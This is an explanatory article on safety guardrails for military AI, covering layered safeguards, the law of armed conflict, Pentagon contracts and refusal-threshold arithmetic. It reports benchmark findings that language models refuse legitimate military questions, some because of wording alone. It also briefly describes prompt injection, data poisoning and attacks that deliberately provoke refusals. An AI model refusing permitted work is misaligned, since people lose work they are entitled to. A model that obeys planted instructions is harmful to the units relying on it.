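# Safety Guardrails for Military AI: Design and Oversight

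## What guardrails are and where armed forces use AI

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is any technical, contractual or procedural measure that keeps an AI system within set limits. Examples include training that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, a contract clause that forbids a customer from using the chatbot for mass surveillance, and a standing order that an officer must approve every target a computer recommends.

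Armed forces were using AI long before today's chatbots. In the 1990s the US military planned the movement of people and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. In 2017 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) set up Project Maven to pick out possible targets in large volumes of battlefield data. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, traces this history and cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

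Much of the newest military software runs on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate new text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google designed these models and their safeguards for the public. A member of the public who asks a chatbot how to rank people for killing probably intends harm, but a targeting officer who asks the same thing may be doing a lawful job.

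### One request through the layers

The consumer version of OpenAI's ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A planning officer might type the same request into a model on a classified military network.

One layer is the contract between the military and the supplier, the company that builds the model or sells access to it. The contract is signed before the officer types anything, and it sets out the permitted uses. It might rule out autonomous weapons but allow a planning staff to use the model to rank targets. The contract cannot stop a forbidden request by itself, so it depends on the other layers or on somebody enforcing it afterwards.

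The network then checks the officer's identity, clearance and role, which determine the officer's permission to use particular models, data and tools. These limits can also block useful work. In September 2026, an official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform had no connection through which other programs could call the models, and that it could not work inside an email inbox. The official was describing lost productivity, but the same restriction also prevents a model from sending an email written in error.

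The request then reaches a classifier, a separate program that reads a model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks forbidden ones. A classifier tuned for the public might block anything about airstrikes, while one tuned for a planning staff might let the request through and flag content about chemical weapons instead.

If the request passes, the model may still refuse it because of its safety training. The supplier has used examples and feedback to train the model to decline certain requests that it treats as unsafe or forbidden. This training changes how likely a refusal is but does not set a fixed rule, so the same question in different words can get a different result. Suppliers can also train a military version to refuse less. The Intercept obtained a contract document containing a request to OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that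 the final contract contains the phrase.

If the model returns a ranked list of targets, no strike should follow from the list alone. The officer compares it with the underlying imagery and reports, a military lawyer may advise, and an authorized commander approves or rejects each target. The effectiveness of this human approval layer depends on how thoroughly people check the list.

The last layer is a log of who queried the model, what it returned and who approved the output, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened. A log cannot prevent a strike, but without one nobody may learn that the earlier layers failed. Who can read the log also matters, because a supplier may see very little of what a military customer does with its model. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI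 company Anthropic, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether US forces had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

Engineers call this arrangement defence-in-depth. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes AI developers adopting it across training, deployment and later monitoring. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the full report that followed, quotes the reason for using several layers: "so that if one safeguard fails, other safeguards may still prevent harm". For example, if three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, only one in a thousand would get past all three.

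Independence is a strong assumption, though. A strike request worded as routine logistics may get past both the classifier and the safety training for the same reason. Wrongful refusals also add up. If each of the three layers wrongly stops 2% of legitimate requests, again independently, together they stop almost 6%. Hogan Lovells also cites the report's conclusion that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that evidence from real-world conditions remains limited.

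OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes the layers of protection in a real military deployment: the company's safety stack (the safeguards a supplier runs around a model, including safety training, classifiers and monitoring), cloud-only delivery, company staff with security clearances, the contract wording and existing law. OpenAI argues that combining these layers makes its limits easier to enforce. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows that most of the layers sit outside the model.

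### From travel forms to weapons

The most widespread military use of AI is office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, launched in December 2025 and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Staff can use ChatGPT there for repetitive jobs such as filling out travel forms, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Some office work carries risks. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes a trial in which AI helps manage the classification of military information, where an error could expose a secret.

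In intelligence analysis, AI sorts more images, intercepts and reports than people could review. Project Maven began with neural networks that recognised and classified objects in battlefield data. The software company Palantir later took over the project, and the Belfer Center now describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as a flagship of NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme. In September 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that US users of Maven can also use ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

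A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, leaving the decision to a person. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar denied that AI picks the targets and called targeting a process. The figures come from an executive whose company sells the system. If they are accurate, the planner has about 14 seconds per strike, so any careful checking has to happen elsewhere in the process. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which process satellite imagery, intercepted messages and drone footage to support targeting, are also decision-support systems.

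Autonomous weapons, at the far end of the range, can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In July 2026 the manufacturer Allen Control Systems announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen its Bullfrog, an AI-powered weapon for use against drones. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, calls it an autonomous weapon system, but a person may still approve each shot, since a military can run the same hardware either way. Such weapons do not need a chatbot. For example, The Intercept cites an August 2026 *New York Times* report on fully autonomous drones that steer by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips.

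No single guardrail setting suits all of these uses. A filter that blocks discussion of killing doesn't hinder a clerk filling out a travel form, but it makes the same model useless to an intelligence analyst who has to read about killing for work. Loosening the filter for everyone would give more than 3 million people an assistant that can help plan strikes, though most of them have no role in planning strikes. Human approval can't work the same way everywhere either. A person can read every travel form before it goes out, but cannot always approve every shot at a swarm of incoming drones. A drone that has lost its radio link can't send back logs and receives no typed requests that it could refuse, so its limits have to be built into the weapon before launch.

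### Command, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict

Military guardrails add to a system of control that is much older than AI. That system is based mainly on the chain of command, the line of authority along which orders pass. In the United States, it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the senior commanders responsible for regions or functions, and then to individual units. Commanders answer for the forces under them and remain responsible for tasks they delegate. Service members must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. An AI model has no rank and cannot stand trial, so responsibility for acting on its output stays with the people who use it and approve the result.

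Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how a force may use weapons. They are often stricter than the law. For instance, the law might permit an attack on an ammunition truck, while the rules of engagement require a general's approval if the truck is near a hospital. Commanders change these rules from one mission to the next and usually keep the details secret, so a supplier cannot train them into a model months in advance. The military has to apply them through layers it controls, such as access permissions and human approval.

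The law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, stands above both. Three of its principles matter most for AI, and all three appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual includes versions of these principles.

Distinction requires a force to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Image recognition can help by finding a rifle in a picture, but the picture may not contain the context needed to tell whether the person holding it is a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding livestock.

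The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. Software may estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, and a person must answer for the decision about whether the expected harm is excessive.

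The principle of precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The duty continues until the strike, so attackers cannot rely in the afternoon on a target list that was accurate in the morning without checking it again. AI can also help attackers take these precautions. The Belfer Center group describes warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians who have wandered into the area or symbols that mark humanitarian sites.

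### How commercial models reached military networks

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The money was for "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question. OpenAI's award had become public the month before, and DefenseScoop reported that it was for prototypes in both "warfighting and enterprise domains". According to The Intercept's contract documents, all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat, advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and forecast the risks of their own products.

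In 2026, more companies agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Anthropic's model Claude was already in use on them, inside Maven, but the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred Anthropic as a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified use on 27 February, with a clause that lets its engineers work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements.

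On 1 May the Pentagon announced a longer list of companies with agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is listed because it now includes xAI, as a letter from Senator Warren's office notes (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. GenAI.mil runs at Level 5, for sensitive but unclassified data. Listed companies did not necessarily have a model working on these networks. Some were still settling their contracts, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), and Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure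 companies rather than model suppliers.

Michael put the transition away from Claude at about 90% complete in September, the same month a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Sankar said the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude by 11 October. It now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, according to Sankar, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which a customer can download and run without the supplier's involvement. GenAI.mil offers Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Sankar added that application developers choose which model to use, so two offices with the same task may be relying on different safety training.

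## Four differences between military and civilian guardrails

In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025), Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, warns against selling an army a consumer model with the ban on discussing violence removed. Eoyang accepts that some civilian guardrails make no sense for a force whose job includes killing, but argues that removing them without suitable replacements could have severe consequences. The replacements have to account for four differences between military and civilian use.

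| | Consumer chatbot | Military system | What the designer does differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Users notice many errors and can often correct them | Errors can kill people who never used the system | Checks before the irreversible step and adds up harm across strikes |
| User | Often anonymous, but visible to the supplier | Identified and under orders, but often invisible to the supplier | Ties permissions to roles and gives the military its own monitoring |
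| Law | Civilian law, including AI law | Law of armed conflict, with wide exemptions from AI law | Derives limits from the law that governs the mission |
| Error | A refusal usually costs little | A refusal, a delay or a wrong answer can kill, and an enemy tries to cause all three | Sets thresholds task by task and plans for attack |

### Harm to people who are not users

A person who gets a bad recipe from a chatbot finds out by cooking it, and companies learn about many faults from users who complain or leave. Targeting software mostly endangers people who don't use it. A family in a misidentified building can't report the error through the software. If the supplier improved the model only from targeting officers' ratings, its answers might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. The designer needs evidence from outside the user base, such as assessments made after strikes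 and casualty reports from aid groups and journalists.

Many of these errors are also permanent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend designing AI systems so that people can reverse their actions. A clerk can withdraw an incorrect travel form, but the effects of weapons are harder to reverse. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a missile that homes in on enemy radars. Nobody supervises the missile after the pilot fires it, and it will strike a radar even if the radar is on top of a hospital.

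The checks on such a weapon have to come before launch. With a planning model, the designer can let the model draft freely, because an officer can discard the drafts, and strictly limit any connection through which it could send coordinates to a weapon. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, meaning that each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

Speed can increase the harm even when every answer is correct. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that AI tools raised the number of targets that Israeli forces identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law of armed conflict applies the proportionality test to each strike separately. Suppose every target was lawful, each strike was expected to kill one civilian, and commanders rightly judged each strike proportionate. A force that struck every target would expect to kill 50 civilians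 a year at the old rate and 100 a day at the new one, without breaking the rule. A guardrail that checks each request separately would approve all of them. To address the total harm, the designer has to count across requests, for instance by showing commanders the expected deaths for the whole campaign or by capping the daily number of targets at what the staff can properly check.

The data that reaches the model needs guardrails too. US forces struck an Iranian school on the first day of the war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that the evidence so far suggests wider failures in the targeting system, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. That evidence points away from the April claim in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) that Claude, working inside Maven, had almost certainly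 picked out the school. Requiring a recent image before any building goes on a target list might catch an error in an old file, which safety training inside a model can't correct.

### Identified users and distant suppliers

A consumer chatbot has little information about the person typing. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could be used for marketing or fraud. The supplier can't tell which from the request, so it must either block some honest users or help some dishonest ones.

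The identity checks on a military network supply some of the missing context. The designer can also use them to choose a filter, so that a targeting officer and a payroll clerk who type the same sentence get different treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that giving a model extensive personal information breaks the rule of least privilege and creates a new way for data to leak. The model doesn't need the personnel file, because the access system can sort users and pass on only a permission level.

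An account's credentials can be stolen, and its real owner can also be a threat. Eoyang points to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that used the stolen credentials of legitimate users. Edward Snowden spent years learning the National Security Agency's systems, but Eoyang worries that an AI tool trained on military network designs could show a novice the loopholes. Permissions based on role therefore need a second check based on behaviour. For example, a supply clerk who starts asking how the network detects large downloads deserves attention, whatever the clerk's clearance.

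Military users are also under orders. A consumer who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, while a service member may have to use the one their unit has adopted. But Kane and Chaudhry note that people in the field bypass systems they don't trust. If a guardrail blocks too much ordinary work, some users will probably turn to tools that keep no logs. Training needs to teach users to catch a fluent model's fabrications, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has too few users trained to do this.

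A supplier has much less control over a military system than over a consumer product. It can read consumers' flagged conversations, suspend their accounts within hours and change a filter overnight, but on a classified network it may see none of the traffic. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 restricts suppliers further. As Fudan University quotes it, no company may be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a national security AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

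This clause protects a unit from losing its software mid-operation. It could also delay a supplier that discovers a new way to trick its model and wants to install a fix that changes the model's behavior. The designer has to give the military its own monitoring staff and its own way to switch the system off, and to agree in advance on a fast process for urgent fixes.

### Different permissions, different law

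Killing an enemy fighter in an armed conflict is usually lawful for a soldier and murder for a civilian. Soldiers may also deceive the enemy and jam its radios. But some rules are stricter in war than at home. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. A soldier may fake a retreat, but may not fake a surrender in order to kill the people who come to accept it. A designer who simply deleted the ban on violence from the civilian rules would get both cases wrong. The limits have to come from the law that governs the mission, so they must change when a unit moves from combat to disaster relief.

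Civilian AI law gives designers of military AI little help. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used, "with or without ...". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. It also covers systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for those purposes.

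Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes how the word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells an image-recognition system only to an army, the Act does not apply. If the company also sells the system to hospitals, it must make the product comply, but the army's own use stays exempt. If the police later borrow the army's version to watch a crowd, the Act applies to that use and the police must ensure compliance. An army that adopts a civilian system may therefore receive safeguards that the Act required, but the Act does not require the army to keep them.

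According to Recital 24, the exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and because public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 of the Act but left the exemption, in paragraph 3, unchanged. The exemption's boundary is still uncertain because, as Verfassungsblog observes, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves a similar gap. The European Commission (2025) notes that the convention does not cover national defence, and that it excludes national security activities on the understanding that states still respect human rights law.

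The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the U.S. military's own systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate in accordance with applicable laws and policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains the four terms. A reliable system performs as required, a robust one holds up beyond the expected conditions, a steerable one can be steered to the commander's intent, and a controllable one lets people control it when it drifts. A system could meet all four requirements and still help a commander carry out an unlawful plan, so the legal requirement is also needed.

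Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, suggests how to build that requirement in. Sullivan reads the law of armed conflict as applying to design choices as well as to the strike itself, at least in high-stakes operations, and says developers should make systems for those operations "lawful by default". For instance, a planning tool might keep a building off the target list until somebody has recorded why it is a military objective.

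### Errors in both directions

A filter that suits the public can be wrong for an army because the right threshold for blocking a request depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful request, and *R* the damage from refusing a legitimate one. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently when *p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*). If a harmful answer would do 999 times as much damage as a false refusal, the filter should block anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, it should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not.

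Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula explains the Pentagon's interest in models that rarely refuse. It also shows why a single low refusal rate for the whole force would be wrong for some requests. *R* is large when a medic asks how to treat nerve agent exposure and small when a clerk asks for help with a form. *H* is enormous for help making a nerve agent, whoever asks. The designer therefore has to set thresholds task by task.

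Delay works the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. The proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds can be too long for a system like the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. Its crew can switch on an algorithm that targets and shoots at incoming missiles when there are too many for people to handle, and a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about a mile in five seconds.

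Exempting defensive systems also carries risks. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries over Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry describe the batteries as working in a largely automatic mode, which had led crews to trust them. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Waiting to fire might have saved the three aircrew, but the same delay might kill the crew of a ship under missile attack.

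Civilian engineers often handle malfunctions with a fail-safe, which puts the system into a safe state. A faulty lift, for example, stops and its passengers wait. An air defence battery has no equivalent safe state, because switching it off leaves the people it protects exposed to attack. Its designer has to choose a fallback for each mission, such as handing control to a crew that has practised without the software, and then test whether the crew can take over in time.

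In war, an enemy may also try to cause errors deliberately. Solomon, in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, lists data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the data that a model learns from or looks up, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Consumer models face these attacks too, but a hostile state can spend years on them. An enemy could also exploit the guardrails themselves. If a filter blocks every document that mentions nerve agents, an enemy may be able to stop the model from translating routine radio messages by adding the phrase to them. Testing therefore has to cover attacks that provoke refusals as well as attacks that get forbidden answers.

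### Is military AI "abnormal"?

These differences call for different settings, but they don't show that the military will choose them less well than a company would. Sullivan argues that it may well do so. He starts from Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with market pressure, liability and regulation checking careless use. They exclude military AI from their analysis because of its classified capabilities and "unique dynamics". Sullivan describes those dynamics and calls military AI an "abnormal" technology.

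One difference is competition. A hospital can usually wait for better evidence before it buys an AI tool, but an army that waits may face an enemy that already has one. Sullivan quotes the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, which treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, exercises that make no meaningful use of AI can have their funding reviewed.

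Armed forces also leave others to bear much of the harm from their mistakes. Sullivan points to the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four competing AI companies, where taxpayers would bear the losses if some of the companies failed. But buying from several suppliers also protects against losing one, and the Pentagon needed that protection when it barred Claude. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology programme, is a stronger example because it puts people at risk. It invites foreign companies to test weapons at the front, and its head has advertised that they need not wait months for permits. If a prototype fails, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the consequences.

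Secrecy hides many of the mistakes made with military AI. In civilian use, a judge can notice when a chatbot invents a legal precedent, and applicants can sue when a hiring program discriminates. Classification keeps outsiders from the data they would need to judge a targeting system, and the state secrets privilege can block a lawsuit. Often the military doesn't report an error because it still believes it hit the right person. Sullivan cites military researchers who found that misidentification caused about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012.

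One counterargument is that armed forces have restraints that consumer companies lack. Horowitz told Schneider that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries", because the people who use an unreliable weapon may die. He describes armed forces as fairly conservative institutions with test procedures, training, standard operating procedures and a responsible human behind each use of force. A company can release a chatbot to millions of people without any of these safeguards. About 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s, mostly running simple, predictable programs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also describes militaries as often conservative about new technology, but adds that in nuclear matters their caution depends on how confident they are that they could strike back after an attack.

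The reply is most convincing for a weapon whose failure can endanger its own crew. It is less convincing for software that picks the wrong building, because that error may not harm the user. Horowitz also sees a gap among senior leaders, who may trust an AI dashboard without understanding it and aren't necessarily subject to the procedures and incentives that discipline troops in the field. Most of the language models described so far do planning and analysis, so the reply is less convincing for them too.

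Discipline also requires people and time. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the department now has to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their release. The Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes the same problem in battlefield software, which militaries are adopting faster than they are developing doctrine, training and oversight. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* goes further, arguing that no evidence shows military AI meets even rudimentary principles of safety engineering. That claim is hard to reconcile with the long testing history of systems such as the Patriot, but it is a fair challenge to a chatbot fielded in a month. A related paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argues that AI developers are lowering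 the thresholds for acceptable risk.

Sullivan's argument therefore fits recent US practice with language models better than it fits military technology in general. The restraints Horowitz describes are real, but a government can weaken them, and secrecy makes this harder for outsiders to notice.

### What medicine and aviation do

Civilian systems can also kill through both missed detections and false alarms. A scan-reading program can cause a death by missing a tumour or by sending a healthy patient to unnecessary surgery. An aircraft's collision warning can come too late or send the pilot into a dangerous manoeuvre for no reason. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026), AI weapons will probably share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including hallucinations and poor handling of uncertainty.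 The paper puts such weapons in the highest risk category and recommends rigorous testing and governance instead of outright bans.

Medicine and aviation have not lowered their standards to solve the problem. Sullivan notes that doctors are slow to adopt AI partly because they can face liability for harm from tools that are not yet part of standard practice. This caution also means they may miss tumours that a good tool would have caught. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI in aviation has had to meet the existing safety standards, mainly because regulators can penalise companies that fall short.

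EU law also gives civil aviation special treatment, but not the same kind as the military. Under the AI Act, as the European Union's 2026 revision confirms, aviation keeps its own certification and enforcement bodies, and the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The requirements therefore reach airliners through aviation rules, but the Act provides no such route for targeting systems.

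Some of aviation's methods would transfer easily. Air forces already investigate their own crashes, and a military could set up a similar team that is independent of the unit involved and has the security clearances and access to read the logs behind a strike. Knowing when to send the team is harder, because a strike on the wrong house, unlike a crash, can look like a success until someone finds out who lived there.

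## Which requests a military model should answer, refuse or report

Setting a refusal threshold for each task requires knowing how often current models turn away legitimate military work, and why they do it.

### Why civilian safety training misfires

Safety training teaches a model to decline many requests involving violence, weapons or terrorism, which are reasonable warning signs when the public is asking. But an army engineer who clears roadside bombs has to ask how they work, in much the same words as a bomber would. Unless the surrounding system passes on the engineer's role, the model can base its response only on the wording of the request.

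A model may refuse a harmless question because of its wording. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. Two models refused questions about weapons control status, the setting that tells a unit when it may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". Another refused questions about the law of neutrality. The correct answers were published rules, most of which restrain soldiers. Refusals were rare, at 1.7% for the model that refused most often, but they tended to involve serious subjects such as the treatment of detainees.

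Open questions produce far more refusals. In March 2026 EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models to the military, published *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). The team put 221 questions to 31 public models and 3 military ones. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the questions without help from AI, aiming for ones that were realistic, common and likely to trigger a refusal. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and another model sorted the flagged replies into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance.

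Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7%) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2% and GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and 16.6% with it on. The three military models, all EdgeRunner's, answered 3.0%, 63.7% and 69.5%. The company built the first by tuning an open-weight OpenAI model for military work, and the original also answered 3.0%, so training a model on military subjects evidently does not make it more likely to answer questions about them. Developers can reduce refusals, but this somewhat lowers accuracy on other tasks.

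The veterans picked questions that they expected models to refuse, so these percentages don't show how often a soldier would be refused on a normal working day. Every model answered a larger share of the 1,500 variations on the questions that the team used AI to write. The scoring also ignores accuracy, so a confident mistake about treating a wound counts as an answer. Every question is legitimate, so a model that helped anyone with anything would score 100%. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models don't suit soldiers. The large suppliers have since released newer models.

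Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three slightly newer commercial models and six open ones in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from real wars since 1945, removed the country names and asked each model to recommend a course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4%.

| Test | Task | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answer 221 open questions chosen as likely to cause refusals | 25.8% to 98.2% (public models) |
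| Li and colleagues | Recommend a course of action in 136 battle scenarios | 0.7% to 18.4% |
| Johns and colleagues | Pick one of three answers to 519 questions about military rules | 0% to 1.7% |

The three teams tested different models, but much of the gap in refusal rates probably comes from differences in their questions. Johns and colleagues, for instance, checked their questions by hand to exclude violent content. A refusal rate therefore means little without the list of requests used to measure it.

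Refusals are also a poor guide to whether a model respects the law. Among the three commercial models that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, yet its recommendations complied with the law of armed conflict less often (88.5% against 92.0%). Li and colleagues conclude that refusals and compliance are completely unrelated, which goes further than their figures support, since the three smallest models refused less than 2% of scenarios and complied only 31% to 39% of the time. But those models were weaker at everything, so their low compliance may have little to do with their low refusal rate.

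The geographical pattern is harder to defend. All three commercial models refused the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, even though the violence and legal dilemmas were comparable. A planning staff could find that its software works in one theatre and fails in another for reasons unrelated to whether the plan is lawful.

### When refusing costs less than answering

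The formula given earlier for blocking a request can be worked out for particular users. Let p be the probability that the person asking would misuse the answer. Let C_r be the cost of a false refusal and C_h the cost of helping a misuser (*R* and *H* in the earlier version). The model should refuse when

p > C_r / (C_r + C_h).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they can be measured in any unit. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone asks how a certain homemade bomb is triggered. If the person is an anonymous member of the public, a false refusal leaves some curiosity unsatisfied, a harm of 1, while helping a bomber does a harm of 1,000. The threshold for refusing is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the person is a verified bomb-disposal technician, a false refusal could leave a live device in a street, so its harm might be 50. The harm of helping a misuser is still 1,000,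 so the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. The system should therefore tolerate a probability of misuse almost 48 times as high before it refuses the technician.

Verifying a user's identity also changes p, the probability that the user is planning an attack. If one anonymous user in 200 were planning an attack, p would be 0.5%, and the model should refuse. If one verified technician in 5,000 were, p would be 0.02%, and the model should answer. But if someone logs in to the technician's account at night from an unknown device, that person may be a thief. If this raises p to 10%, the model should refuse.

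The calculation changes again if the system can check who is asking before it answers. Suppose a call to the technician's supervisor carries a loss of 1 and always exposes an impostor. Calling first is then better than answering outright when p is above 0.1% and better than refusing outright when p is below 98%, so it is the best response over nearly the whole range. The true range is narrower, because real checks miss some impostors and a technician kneeling beside a bomb may not have time for a phone call.

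The rule's threshold is sensitive to errors in the estimated harms. If the harm from helping a misuser is rated 100 instead of 1,000, the technician's threshold jumps from 4.8% to 33%. The rule also applies to one request at a time, so a misuser can split a forbidden plan into questions that each look innocent. It adds together harms to different people, such as a soldier who needs the answer and a civilian who might die because of it. Finally, it accounts only for danger from people who should not have the answer. An unlawful order may come from an officer with a genuine account, a valid clearance and full authority over the unit, and verifying the officer's identity does not show that the order is lawful.

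### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They include a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, labelled P00003, that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". The papers don't describe the requests that these models should stop refusing.

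OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after the company rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

The records are less clear. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. In a separate document signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same number, P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document with the disputed phrase was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days after that said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date. The contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February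 for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but all of its text is blacked out.

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the phrase. It is unclear from the public record whether the company ever accepted it. In its statement about the February contract, OpenAI says that it is not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it won't remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

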